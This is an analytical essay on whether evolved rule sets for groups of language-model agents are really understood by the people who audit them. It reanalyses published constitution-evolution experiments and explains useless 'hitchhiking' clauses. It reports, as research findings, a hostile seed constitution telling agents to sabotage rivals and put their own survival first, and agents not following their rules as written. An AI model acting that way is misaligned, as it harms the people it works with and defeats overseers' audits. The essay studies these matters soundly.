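# Whether Evolved Rule Sets That Look Readable Are Understood by Their Readers

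## What evolved rule sets are and what it means to understand one

An evolved rule set is a list of rules that a computer has found by evolutionary search. A program produces many candidate lists, tests each one, keeps those that score well and alters them to make the next batch. Researchers use this method to write instructions for AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions, and some now use it for groups of agents that have to work together. In a group, the rules determine, for example, which agent fetches which material and when an agent should use a turn to send a message.

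A neural network stores what it has learned in a great mass of numbers, while an evolved rule set is short and legible. It might be seven sentences or a dozen comparisons, so its makers often call it interpretable. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, say their format of evolved if-then rules ensures "full interpretability". Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, argue that people can inspect, audit and modify the plain-language rules their search produced. Both claims rely heavily on legibility. Whether someone who has read a rule set also knows what it does is a separate question, and the way the search works gives some reason for doubt.

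### How evolutionary search works

Sloss and Gustafson (2019), in *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review*, introduce evolutionary algorithms with the example of a chemist who does not know which mixture will work. The chemist tests a batch of mixtures, picks out the promising ones and builds the next batch from those. An evolutionary algorithm replaces the chemist's decisions with a mechanical procedure. It keeps a population of candidates, each a complete attempt at a solution. It runs every candidate and gives it a number, its fitness, for how well it performed. It then selects parents for the next generation, and fitter candidates are more likely to be chosen. In one common scheme, the tournament, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent, so a mediocre candidate can still be chosen if the others drawn are worse.

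Offspring must differ from their parents for the rule sets to improve. Mutation makes a random change to one candidate. In BASIL, it can alter the variable, comparison sign or threshold in a condition, change the action a rule triggers, or add or remove a whole rule. Crossover combines two parents into a child. In BASIL, the child gets the first few rules of one parent and the remaining rules of the other. Neither operation depends on what a rule is for. In newer systems, a language model writes the changes and can combine two rules based on what they mean. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from several language-model agents, calls this "semantically meaningful recombination".

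Many searches also split the population into separate groups, which Sloss and Gustafson describe as islands, with canoes that occasionally carry a few members between them. Isolation lets the groups evolve in different directions and keeps one early success from taking over the whole population, while the exchanges spread what evolves in one group to the others. Kumar and colleagues use three islands of ten rule sets each, and every five rounds they send the top fifth of each island to the next.

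The algorithm scores each rule set as a unit, and also copies it and moves it between islands as a unit. If a list of eight rules does well because of three of them, the other five also pass into the next generation and onto other islands, and the score doesn't show which rules helped. Specialists call this hitchhiking, and they call the growth of candidates without a matching gain in fitness bloat. When the agents are language models, the score is only an estimate, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and the same rules can lead to different outcomes on different runs. Kumar and colleagues average only two runs per candidate during the search, so a rule set can be selected through luck, including any clause that contributed nothing to its score.

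### Symbolic rules and plain-language rules

The older kind of rule set consists of symbols. Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary search that breeds computer programs, usually represents a program as a tree, in which each operation branches into the things it operates on. Luke and Spector (1996), in *Evolving Teamwork and Coordination with Genetic Programming*, evolved programs of this sort for teams of agents in a simulated predator and prey world. An invented rule for one predator might look like this:

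`(if (< distance-to-prey distance-to-teammate) chase-prey move-away-from-teammate)`

The root of the tree is `if`, and its three branches hold a test, the action to take when the test succeeds, and the action to take when it fails. Crossover can replace any branch with one from another tree. The rule is easy to read: chase when the prey is closer than your teammate, otherwise spread out. But the benefit of spreading out depends on what the teammate's program does, which the tree does not show.

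BASIL uses a flatter format, an ordered list of if-then rules. Shahnazari and colleagues built it for single-agent control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, but the format would suit a member of a team equally well. Each condition compares one measured quantity with a threshold. The program checks the rules from top to bottom and carries out the first one whose conditions all hold, and a fallback action covers every situation that no rule matches. Here is an invented list for a warehouse robot:

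1. If battery is below 20%, go to the charger.
2. If carrying a load and less than one metre from the shelf, unload.
3. If battery is below 10%, stop and call for help.
4. Otherwise, move towards the next order.

Rule sets can also be written in plain language. Kumar and colleagues call theirs a constitution, a set of rules that each have a short name, some guidance in natural language and a priority. The text goes into every agent's prompt, the written input that a language model receives before it responds. In their simulation, the agents collect materials on a grid for their team's building project. The top rule of the best constitution, named "Deposit First", begins: "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." It then forbids moving or gathering on that turn and ends with the reason that depositing "keeps contribution high".

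That one rule therefore has several clauses, a clause being the smallest part that someone could remove or change by itself: a condition, an instruction, a prohibition and a justification. The justification is new, because a symbolic rule has no room for one, and its reader has to work out why the warehouse robot unloads at one metre. Plain-language rules often include their explanation, and *RELIC* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of the definition. In that system, language models improve the private programs of several cooperating agents. The agents pass one another short written principles, and each principle describes the context where it applies, a decision rule and the intended effect on coordination.

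### Apparent meaning and causal role

A competent reader who looks at a clause comes away with an idea of what it requires and why it helps. That is its apparent meaning. Its causal role is the difference it makes to behaviour and results, which someone can establish only by changing or removing it and running the agents again. For results the definition fits in one line. If F(R) is the average fitness of a rule set R over many runs, and R − c is the same rule set without clause c, then the contribution of the clause is

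F(R) − F(R − c).

The same comparison applies to behaviour, using a record of the agents' actions instead of the score. A clause can change what agents do without changing the score.

Nguyen and colleagues compute a similar quantity for whole programs. They put one agent's revised program into the current team, hold the other members fixed, and subtract the team's old score from its new one. They point out that the difference measures how well the program suits its current teammates and is only weak evidence of its quality in isolation. A clause's causal role likewise depends on the rule set, the agents and the environment, and can change when any of them does.

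Apparent meaning and causal role can come apart in several ways. The examples below are invented, and all of them concern warehouse robots.

| Kind of clause | Example | What the clause does |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | "If battery is below 10%, stop and call for help," placed below a rule that sends every robot under 20% to the charger | Nothing, ever, because the charger rule always acts first |
| Dormant | "If the lift fails, use the ramp" | Nothing in tests where the lift never failed, and a great deal on the day it does |
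| Redundant | "Wait outside an aisle until it is empty," in a set that also contains "Never enter an aisle with another robot in it" | Nothing by itself, since either rule alone prevents collisions |
| Effective for another reason | "Announce your destination before moving, so that others can plan around you" | Reduces jams, because the announcement uses up a turn and spaces the robots out; no robot makes use of the message |

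The inert clause is rule 3 of the list given earlier. It looks like a sensible safety measure, so a reader who takes the rules one at a time will probably think the robot has a precaution that it lacks. Because the rules are symbolic, a careful auditor can prove that rule 3 has no effect, since every battery level below 10% is also below 20%. Such a proof is rarely possible for rules in plain language, because a language model processes the whole prompt, including the parts whose conditions never hold. A sentence about an emergency that cannot happen might still make an agent more cautious in other situations.

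Deleting an inert clause doesn't change a test's result, and neither does deleting a dormant one if the test never creates the situation that triggers it. The difference is important in practice, because an engineer who deletes the rule about the lift removes a working safeguard. Telling the two apart requires either an argument about which situations can arise or a test that deliberately creates the missing one.

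Redundancy causes a different problem. Each of the two aisle rules appears to do nothing when it is removed alone, but the robots collide when both are removed. To catch this, a reader has to delete clauses in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A rule set of 20 clauses allows 20 single deletions, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

The announcement rule is the hardest of the four to interpret, because deleting it increases jams, which seems to confirm that the robots were planning around one another's messages. Finding the real mechanism would require varying the parts of the rule separately, for instance by replacing the announcement with a silent pause of the same length. An engineer who believed the stated reason might try to improve the system by giving the robots a faster radio, so that announcing no longer took a turn. That would remove the pause that had been preventing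 jams, and the jams would return.

These labels may not hold in every situation. One form of feedback in RELIC compares the full team with the team minus one agent, and describes the situations in which that agent is decisive, redundant or harmful. An agent can be all three at different moments, and so can a clause. A clause that does net harm may even survive for generations if the rest of its rule set raises the score by more than the clause lowers it.

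### The agents that act and the people who audit

A symbolic rule, such as one that compares a battery level with 20, has one exact reading, so a person who works through it gets the same answer as the program that runs it. A plain-language rule is read both by the agents that act on it and by an auditor, who may be a person or another language model, trying to predict what the agents will do. The rule's apparent meaning is how the auditor interprets it, while its causal role depends on how the agents respond to it.

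Writers on evolved constitutions tend to assume that agents and auditors read the rules the same way. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that evolves the constitutions of two opposed factions against each other, describes agents as following the rules "verbatim" when they decide what to do. This is a fair description of the intention, but whether agents actually do this needs evidence, because a language model responds to everything in its prompt rather than executing a sentence as a computer executes a comparison. In the original constitution experiments, the prompt included up to 25 earlier messages as well as the rules. An agent might skip a clause that the auditor finds clear, or respond strongly to a phrase that the auditor would dismiss as padding.

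Two agents that both try to follow a rule can still act differently. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a principle that advises deferring a task when a less busy teammate has a clear advantage in processing it. In their system, each agent must turn the principle into a program that uses only the information available to that agent. One agent may be able to look up how busy its teammates are, while another sees only its own work and has to guess. An auditor who knows the principle therefore still does not know what either agent will do. An auditing model might interpret the principle more like the agents do than a person would, particularly if it is the same model, but this also needs to be tested.

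### Four levels of understanding

"Understanding a rule set" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement about interpretability comes from sliding between them.

The least demanding form of understanding is restating a rule accurately in other words. Anyone who reads English can do this with Deposit First, and so can any current language model. Restating requires only the text, so it works equally well on clauses that matter and clauses that do nothing. Someone could restate the warehouse robot's emergency rule correctly without noticing that the robot will not stop.

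A reader who can correctly predict what the agents will do in a given situation knows more. Kumar and colleagues claim this much when they write that a practitioner can examine their rule on broadcasting and "understand exactly when agents will communicate". They base this on the rule's wording, which is specific and leaves little room for interpretation. That makes the prediction reasonable, but it is still a prediction about language models, and testing it requires readers to record forecasts beforehand and compare them with what the agents did. Forecasting group behaviour is harder still. A person can trace a single decision through an if-then list by hand and still be unable to predict how six agents with the same list will interfere with one another over forty turns.

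Being able to predict what a rule set will do is different from knowing which clauses produce the result. Someone who has watched the warehouse for a week may correctly predict that robots never collide, without knowing that two rules each suffice to prevent it. The same observer would correctly predict that a robot at 8% battery heads for the charger, but might credit the wrong rule. Identifying the responsible clauses requires intervention, because the text and the behaviour together are often compatible with several explanations.

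The most demanding kind of understanding is knowing when the rules would stop helping. Deposit First is a real example. In the game, depositing takes one action, and the list of available actions gives no location for it, so an agent that deposits at once gives up a single turn. If the building site were in the far corner of the grid and agents had to walk there, the same rule, still just as readable, would send an agent on a long trip with one piece of wood. A person could have shown by deleting the rule that it drives the score in the original game and still fail to predict this, because the deletion tests all took place where depositing took one action.

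Being able to restate a rule does not imply the other kinds of understanding. Which kinds someone needs depends on what they plan to do, and the three uses that Kumar and colleagues have in mind differ in this respect. Inspecting a constitution may only require reading it. An auditor who signs off on the agents has to predict their behavior, at least in situations where they could do damage. Modifying the rules safely requires knowing which clauses affect the agents' behavior and, if the agents are also moving to a new environment, where the rules stop working.

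## Rule sets evolved for groups of language-model agents, read clause by clause

Kumar and colleagues published all seven rules of the constitution they evolved, including Deposit First, along with the mechanics of the game and counts of what the agents did. An outsider can therefore examine what each rule could have contributed. Several rules cannot do what their wording suggests. For others, the published figures fit more than one explanation.

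### The game, the search and the seven rules

Six agents, in two teams of three, share a six-by-six grid. The Shelter team needs 150 units of wood, and the Market team needs 120 of stone and 30 of gems. A run lasts 40 turns. On each turn an agent takes one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, giving something away, attacking or stealing. It sees only its own tile and the eight around it. Every ten turns a part of the program called the Overseer eliminates whichever agent has deposited least. An agent can therefore survive by depositing more or by keeping a rival from doing so.

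For each run the program computes a score,

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C,

and replaces a negative result with zero. P is the average progress of the two projects, V is the share of agents still alive at the end, and C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, with a maximum of 1. The Overseer always removes four agents, so V cannot exceed one third and S cannot exceed 0.6.

The search started from a hostile constitution, which instructed agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put their own survival first. It ran for 30 iterations on three islands, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both played the agents and rewrote the rules. Kumar and colleagues then compared the winning constitution with the hostile one and two others, running each ten times.

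| Constitution | S | Project progress | Conflict | Messages and gifts, share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile starting rules | 0.000 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Human-written | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Model-written | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The evolved rules easily beat the two rule sets they were compared with, but both are weak baselines. The human-written set has only three general principles (be helpful, be harmless, be honest) and nothing about when to deposit. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the other set in a single attempt, from a prompt that describes the game in detail but leaves out the score. The model that rewrote the rules during evolution saw the score of each rule set it revised.

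These are the seven evolved rules, in shortened form. When more than one applies, the agent is supposed to follow the one with the highest priority.

| Priority | Name | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deposit First | Deposit any resource your team needs at once; do not move or gather on that turn |
| 2 | Survival Focus | Keep your deposit count above the lowest teammate's, since the Overseer eliminates the lowest depositor |
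| 3 | Gather & Deposit | If you carry nothing your team needs and stand on something it does need, gather it |
| 4 | Dynamic Targeting | Move towards the resource your team is shortest of; if an ally is moving to the same tile, take a free one beside it |
| 5 | Share Resources | Give surplus to nearby teammates; do not broadcast unless you find a rich cluster |
| 6 | Report Rich Cluster | On a tile with two or more needed resources, broadcast its coordinates; otherwise avoid broadcasts |
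| 7 | Conflict Avoidance | Do not attack or steal unless someone attacks you in the same turn |

The experiment that Kumar and colleagues call an ablation compares settings of the search. Three searches with one island each reached best scores of 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and two searches with three islands each reached 0.577 and 0.530. They never deleted a rule from the winning constitution and ran the agents again, so readers can judge a single clause only from the logic of the list, the mechanics of the game and the action counts.

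### The rules against the action counts

Rule 6 is the broadcasting rule that Kumar and colleagues chose to illustrate interpretability. Someone who reads it alone would expect many broadcasts, because wood and stone tiles start with three to seven units and nearly every fresh one counts as a rich cluster. Applying the rules' priorities would change that expectation to none. If an agent standing on two units of a resource its team needs is already carrying something needed, rule 1 requires it to deposit. Otherwise, rule 3 requires it to gather. Either action uses up the turn. Higher-priority rules therefore always override the instruction to broadcast, just as the charger rule always overrides the warehouse robot's emergency rule.

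In the one evolved run whose messages the paper prints, the agents broadcast three times, each time about stone on the same tile. Shelter agents have no use for stone, but they may have taken "needed" to include the other team's needs, which the rule's wording allows. Because the agents' behavior is partly random, they may instead have ignored the ranking on those turns. So even with the rule the paper showcases, a reader can't be sure when agents will communicate.

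Rule 5 has a similar problem. An agent that deposits everything useful as soon as it picks it up will rarely have a surplus to give away, at least until its team's project is almost finished. Consistent with this, gifts and messages together make up 0.9% of actions. Allowing for eliminations, six agents have 180 turns between them in a run, so they give or send messages only once or twice per run. Kumar and colleagues also describe a rejected constitution, "Altruistic Helper", that failed because agents gave resources away when they should have deposited them. The instruction to share may well be in the winning set only because it appeared alongside rules that helped.

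But rules 5 and 6 also discourage broadcasting, and if those clauses worked, the only sign in the action counts would be a low number of messages. They could be why agents stopped talking. Kumar and colleagues instead credit Deposit First, which doesn't mention messages at all. They argue that the search found this rule at iteration 23 and that the share of social actions, meaning messages and gifts, then fell from 25% to 0.4%. But the 25% comes from a constitution at iteration 18 on a different island, and the paper doesn't print that constitution's rules, so nobody outside the project can check whether the clauses against broadcasting were introduced at the same time as Deposit First.

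Deposit First plausibly contributed to the silence. An agent that has to deposit cannot spend the turn on a message, and under the human-written rules, agents announced they were carrying wood instead of depositing it. But the rule doesn't apply when an agent is carrying nothing, so the silence on those turns needs another cause. It could be the prohibitions, or that rules 3 and 4 always give an agent something else to do.

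Deposit First is still the clause with the best evidence behind it. Agents under the evolved rules waited an average of 1.1 turns between gathering and depositing, against 3.2 under the human-written rules, and they cite the rule by name in the printed samples of their reasoning. How much the rule helps is unclear because it depends on what a deposit does, and the published description of the simulation is inconsistent. Finishing 91% of both projects takes roughly 270 units, but an agent gathers one unit per action and the whole group has only 180 actions. The average agent also deposits 18.3 times after gathering only 15.3 times. Some quantity in the simulation must therefore differ from its description. If one deposit empties an agent's whole inventory, for example, then carrying several units and depositing them together would save turns. In that case Deposit First would hurt the group's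 performance, and the rest of the constitution would have made up for the loss.

Rule 2 can't give the group the benefit its name suggests. Four agents die in every run whatever they do, so a rule about survival can change who dies but cannot raise V. It could still raise P by making agents work harder out of fear, but then it would work for a different reason than its name suggests. The rule also requires a comparison that agents can't make, because, according to the paper, they cannot see other agents' exact contribution counts.

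In rule 4, the three Shelter agents have nothing to choose between, because their team needs only wood. To follow the clause about avoiding an ally's destination, an agent has to guess where its ally is going, because all agents choose at once. This timing also makes the exception in rule 7 unusable if taken literally, because an agent learns that it was attacked only after the turn is over. No attack occurred in the evolved runs, so the exception was never tested.

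The prohibition in rule 7 looks more useful. In a later version of the grid world, agents without a constitution fought or stole in eight runs out of ten, and agents with these rules never did. That comparison tests the whole list rather than rule 7 alone, and agents busy gathering and depositing have less occasion to fight. Still, it shows that the agents don't avoid fighting and stealing by default.

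Kumar and colleagues think the set as a whole works because agents that share specific rules can predict one another, and so can coordinate without talking. The evidence fits a simpler explanation equally well, which is that the team collects more wood because each agent spends 84% of its actions on productive work instead of 25%. Three agents who each collect wood and never think about their teammates would produce the same improvement. Giving one team member different rules could help distinguish the two explanations, but the experiments did not try this.

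Kumar and colleagues' case for readable rules holds up better than their explanations do. Reading the rules was enough to find, without a simulation, that rules 1 and 3 crowd out the broadcast in rule 6 and that the exception in rule 7 comes too late to use. Nobody could read a neural network's weights that way. Readability makes it easy to form a suspicion about a clause, but the suspicion still needs a test. Specific wording may also make agents more consistent. Scores under the evolved rules had a standard deviation of 0.008, against 0.05 under the human-written ones, although scores so close to the maximum have less room to vary.

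### A punishment rule that almost never punished

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) compared three ways of governing six agents: no rules, rules that the agents propose and vote on during play, and rules evolved in advance with the search just described. They ran each method ten times in each of three games. In a grid world, the evolved rules averaged 0.458 and the voted rules 0.319. In a trading game, where agents with private goals exchange goods in pairs, all three methods scored between 0.419 and 0.438, with no statistically significant differences.

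The evolved list for the grid world has the same seven names in the same order as before and almost the same wording, so it is probably a fuller version of the earlier winner. The agents' instructions now told them to walk to their project's location before depositing, which is close to the distant building site that made Deposit First look fragile. Deposit First still forbids moving while carrying a needed resource, so an agent that took it literally would be unable to move once it had its first piece of wood. Yet the projects reached 92% on average, so either the agents disregarded the prohibition or the program accepted deposits from anywhere. Agents could also now send a message and act in the same turn, which removed the main reason for rationing messages.

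The third game was a public goods game, a standard experiment on cooperation. Each round, every player receives ten tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. With six players, each token contributed brings its giver back only a quarter of a token, so a selfish player keeps everything, although the group earns most if everyone gives everything. Players can also punish: each token spent on punishment removes three from the target. Over 40 rounds the Overseer eliminates four players, this time the poorest. The evolved constitution has three rules:

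- **FullContribution** (priority 1): contribute ten tokens every round.
- **MinimalPunishFreeRider** (priority 3): spend one token punishing each player who gave less than ten in the previous round, but never more than one token in a round.
- **BroadcastCoopIntent** (priority 5): announce each round that you will contribute ten.

The second rule contradicts itself as soon as two players fall short. The evolved set's average score was 0.472, compared with 0.376 for voted rules and 0.336 for no rules. Niranjani and colleagues call punishment a "core mechanism" of the evolved set and note that none of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed that players punish one another at their own expense. They think this omission explains much of the difference in performance.

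If so, how much punishing did the agents do? The paper's tables give C as zero in every run of this game, with or without rules. What zero means depends on the page, because the main text defines C here as free-riding within a team and the appendix defines it as the share of all tokens that players spent on punishment. The tables also print S and P for each run, however, and two of the six players always survive, which fixes 0.3V at 0.1. Anyone can therefore recover C by rearranging the formula, although Niranjani and colleagues do not do so:

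C = (0.5P + 0.1 − S) / 0.2.

In the evolved runs, C is zero to within a rounding error of about 0.004. In the runs without rules, C is not zero; with the multiplier set to 1.0 and random seed 42, for instance, P is 0.643 and S is 0.416, so C is about 0.03. These small values also show which definition of C the program used, because groups without rules contributed very little, and a measure of free-riding would have been far higher.

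The runs with a multiplier of 1.0 allow a cross-check. At that setting the pool pays out exactly what players put in, so contributions move tokens between players without changing the total. Only punishment lowers the total, and each punishment token removes four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. A run with no punishment should end with P at 0.750, below 1 only because eliminated players stop earning. Nine of the ten evolved runs have exactly that value, and the tenth has 0.748, which corresponds to a single punishment token. Groups without rules average 0.654, or about 58 punishment tokens per run, and the recovered values of C give the same count.

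At this multiplier, then, the evolved rules' entire lead over having no rules came from agents punishing less. At 1.5, where contributions do create wealth, a similar calculation shows that about a fifth of the lead came from reduced punishment and the rest from larger contributions. Agents without rules punished one another anyway, and they ended up slightly poorer on average than a group in which nobody contributed or punished.

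### A deterrent that looks like an inert clause

A punishment rule that is never used may still have an effect, because a deterrent that works perfectly is never carried out. The agents may have contributed ten tokens each round because they had read that anything less would bring a fine. They may equally have done so because FullContribution required it, in which case the punishment rule had no effect in these tests. Every player had the same constitution, and the rule might have mattered against an outsider who kept everything.

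A third possibility is that the rule may have helped by restraining punishment, though its name hides this. Agents left to themselves wasted dozens of tokens on punishment, and the rule limits each agent to one token per round. All three explanations predict full contributions and hardly any punishment, so more runs of the complete rule set cannot tell them apart. That would take runs without the rule, or with a player who refuses to contribute.

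Research on people makes the first two explanations plausible. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) note in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* that the threat of punishment is often enough to sustain cooperation with little actual punishing. In their own experiments, students played ten rounds of a public goods game, then ten more in which some groups could punish and others heard a message before every round. The message began "You should contribute 10 tokens in each round", which is nearly FullContribution word for word. In groups with fixed membership, the message raised average earnings to 0.90 New Zealand dollars per round out of a possible 1.00, compared with 0.65 for groups with punishment and 0.68 for groups with neither. The message's effect wore off, and by the last round earnings had dropped to 0.68.

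Language models seem to need the threat of punishment even less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models played a similar game in which they could join a group with rewards and punishments. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, and its ratio of punishment to reward was 0.06, compared with 1.66 for human players. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and had a ratio of zero. The comparison is loose because these models could reward one another, which the agents in the evolved game could not.

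Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, added a punishment stage to a game played by six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The stage lowered final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens out of 20, whereas in human groups it raises them by about 12. At three sizes, the players who contributed more also received more punishment. None of the six models had a rule about whom to punish, and the largest has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-OSS-120B. Even so, the finding makes it risky to assume that punishment disciplines language models because it disciplines people, and Niranjani and colleagues draw on research on people to explain their result.

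### When contributing stops paying

Niranjani and colleagues also tested what happens to the evolved rules when the game changes. They kept the constitution that the search had found at a multiplier of 1.5 and lowered the multiplier to 1.0 and then to 0.75, where the pool shrinks and every contribution makes the group poorer. These are the average scores:

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
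|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When the multiplier falls, the evolved constitution goes from best to worst, although its own score, P, barely changes. This is because P divides the players' wealth by what they would earn if everyone contributed everything, and that amount falls with the multiplier. In tokens, the income of a player who follows FullContribution halves from 15 per round to 7.5, while keeping everything would have earned 10.

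This test gives Niranjani and colleagues their strongest evidence about any single clause. The agents could see the multiplier, yet under the evolved rules they kept contributing almost everything at a loss. FullContribution therefore causes the behaviour its wording suggests. The test also counts in favour of readable rules, because anyone who reads "contribute 10" can work out that the rule will backfire once contributions lose value, and can repair it by adding a condition. For this clause, reading is enough to know when the rule stops helping, which is the most demanding kind of understanding.

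MinimalPunishFreeRider does less well on this test. In eight of the ten evolved runs at 0.75, the players ended up slightly richer than full contribution would have left them, so somebody must have held tokens back, which is the situation the rule describes. Spending on punishment still rounds to zero. Rounding could hide up to about nine tokens in any one run, but only one or two per run when averaged over all ten. The agents would probably have spent more if they had punished as instructed.

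### Penalties that nobody enforced

The groups that made their own rules voted every ten turns, and each agent could propose up to two changes. Twenty-nine of the 30 groups adopted some kind of fine or deduction, always in administrative-sounding language. One public-goods constitution requires each player to contribute between 1% and 10% of its wealth per round and adds that amounts outside this range "are automatically adjusted". It also sets up a redistribution scheme that starts when inequality passes a threshold and a relief fund for players who become very poor.

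Niranjani and colleagues explain that the program made none of the adjustments the rules described, and that agents only read the rules and decided whether to comply. An auditor who had only the text would have described in detail a system of taxes and transfers that did not exist.

In the public-goods game, agents with voted rules still scored higher than agents without rules at all three multipliers, by 0.376 to 0.336 in the main comparison. Their lead in the grid world was too small to rule out chance, and in trading they had none. The agents may have believed that the rules' imaginary tax office was real, or they may have treated the minimum contribution as a sign of what the others expected. At a multiplier of 1.0, however, larger contributions don't change the group's wealth, so neither explanation can account for the gain through contributions. The published figures for that multiplier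 imply about 11 punishment tokens per run with voted rules and 58 without, a difference that accounts for the entire improvement. Rules that appear to be about minimum contributions and redistribution therefore helped there by making agents fine one another less.

With people, an empty threat tends to lose its effect. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, had students play a public goods game for 40 rounds, the same length as the agents' game. When players could send each other disapproval points that cost nothing, contributions rose for the first few rounds, then declined, and ended no higher than in a game without feedback. When punishment cost the target money, contributions kept rising. Language-model agents might learn more slowly that nothing happens to offenders, because they remember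 only the last 25 messages and a vote renews the rules every ten rounds. Round-by-round contributions would show whether the effect fades, but the tables contain only totals for whole runs.

Rules can be enforced when they are programs. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built a simulated fishery in which five agents write laws in Python, test them on a copy of the world and vote on them. The simulation then runs every law that passes, so any fine the law sets is imposed. When fish were plentiful, 75% of runs with self-government lasted to the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of runs without it, but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests.

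A law that runs as code is enforced as written, but voters may still treat a clause as harmless because it has not taken effect yet. Rehm edited a law that removes a member from the group so that the removal came either at once or in a later round. Voters approved the immediate version, whose test run named the member it would remove, 8% of the time. They approved the delayed version, whose test run showed no effect, 55% of the time. Showing voters the full source code did not close this gap. Most of them correctly described the removal in their own words, and many still voted for the delayed version.

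## How useless code survives selection in genetic programming

The instruction to share surplus in Kumar and colleagues' evolved constitution may be a hitchhiker, but that is hard to confirm for a rule in English. In genetic programming, researchers can trace every branch of an evolved program exactly, and they found useless code early. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) recount in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* that it baffled the field's first researchers, who found that in a long enough run, the great majority of the code came to have no effect on what the programs did. Specialists called such code introns, a term borrowed from genetics.

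### Code that never runs and code that runs without effect

An evolved program might set a warehouse robot's speed like this:

`(+ distance-to-shelf (* 0 (- battery distance-to-teammate)))`

The program multiplies its second branch by zero, so the robot's speed depends only on its distance to the shelf. Someone who skims the expression sees three sensor readings and may conclude that the robot adjusts its speed to its teammate or its battery. The computer does work out the difference between those two readings, every time, and then discards it. Compare a branch behind a condition that can never hold:

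`(if (< battery battery) go-to-charger go-to-shelf)`

No number is smaller than itself, so the computer never runs the branch that would send the robot to the charger. Deleting either intron leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. Unlike code that is never reached, code that runs takes up time even when its result is never used, and in some systems that is enough for selection to eliminate it.

Evolution can also build a zero out of other parts, as in `(* (- battery battery) distance-to-teammate)`. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, calls the subtraction in such an expression a constant, because its output is the same for every input. `distance-to-teammate` is an intron in a strict sense, because replacing it could not change the result. Constants are more fragile. If a mutation turns one `battery` into `distance-to-shelf`, the subtraction is no longer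 always zero, and the teammate's distance starts to affect the robot.

A clause in a list of rules can also do nothing until someone edits a different clause. The warehouse robot's emergency rule does nothing as long as the charger rule above it always acts first, but it would start to fire if someone lowered the charger threshold from 20% to 5%.

### Hitchhiking

The search copies whole candidates, so whether a clause spreads depends on how well the candidates that contain it do. This can be written down exactly. Let z be 1 for a candidate that carries the clause and 0 for one that doesn't, let w be the number of copies a candidate leaves on average, and let p be the share of the population that carries the clause. Write w̄ for the mean of w. After selection, the expected share of carriers is the carriers' copies divided by everyone's copies, or E[zw]/w̄. Subtracting the old share gives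 the expected change:

Δp = (E[zw] − p·w̄) / w̄ = Cov(z, w) / w̄.

The expected change in a clause's frequency from selection is the covariance between carrying the clause and fitness, w, divided by mean fitness. This is a special case of what biologists call the Price equation. Mutation and crossover change the frequency further. When the algorithm picks parents in proportion to their scores, w can be the score. With tournaments, w is the number of copies a candidate gets for its rank.

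Suppose ten warehouse rule sets compete, and the algorithm picks parents in proportion to the number of orders each delivers. A set with the clause "Unload as soon as you reach the shelf" delivers eight orders, and a set without it delivers three. Some sets also contain the emergency rule, which never fires.

| Clauses in the set | Sets now | Orders delivered by each | Expected sets in the next generation |
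|---|---|---|---|
| Unload and emergency | 3 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Unload only | 1 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Emergency only | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |

The number of sets with the emergency rule rises from four in ten to an expected 5.4. The equation gives the same figure. E[zw] is 2.7 and p·w̄ is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, so the covariance is 0.7. Dividing that by the mean score of 5 gives an increase of 0.14 in the rule's share. After another generation, the expected share is about 65%. If nothing separates the clauses, the share levels off at 75% once every set has the unload clause, because three of the original four unloading sets also had the emergency rule. If the search had started with only one unloading set, and that set also had the emergency rule, every set would eventually have had both.

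The covariance splits into two parts when the effects of clauses simply add up. Let b be the number of orders that the emergency rule itself adds, and let u be 1 for sets with the unload clause, which adds five orders. Then

Cov(z, w) = b·Var(z) + 5·Cov(z, u).

Here b is zero, so the whole increase comes from the second term, which reflects only that the two clauses happened to occur in the same sets. A harmful clause can spread for the same reason. If the emergency rule made every set that carries it lose one order, b would be −1 and the covariance would be −0.24 + 0.70 = 0.46. The mean score would fall to 4.6, but the rule would still spread from four sets in ten to five.

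To understand the emergency rule, a reader needs to know b, which is what the robots would gain or lose if someone removed the rule. Selection responds to the total rather than to b, and so does a person who concludes that the emergency rule must be important because most of the winning rule sets contain one.

Crossover gradually breaks up these associations, but it takes longer when the rules are close together in the list. BASIL's crossover cuts each parent's list in two. A list of eight rules can be cut in seven places, so if each is equally likely, a cut separates a given pair of neighbouring rules only one time in seven. A useless rule directly below a vital one can therefore stay with it for many generations.

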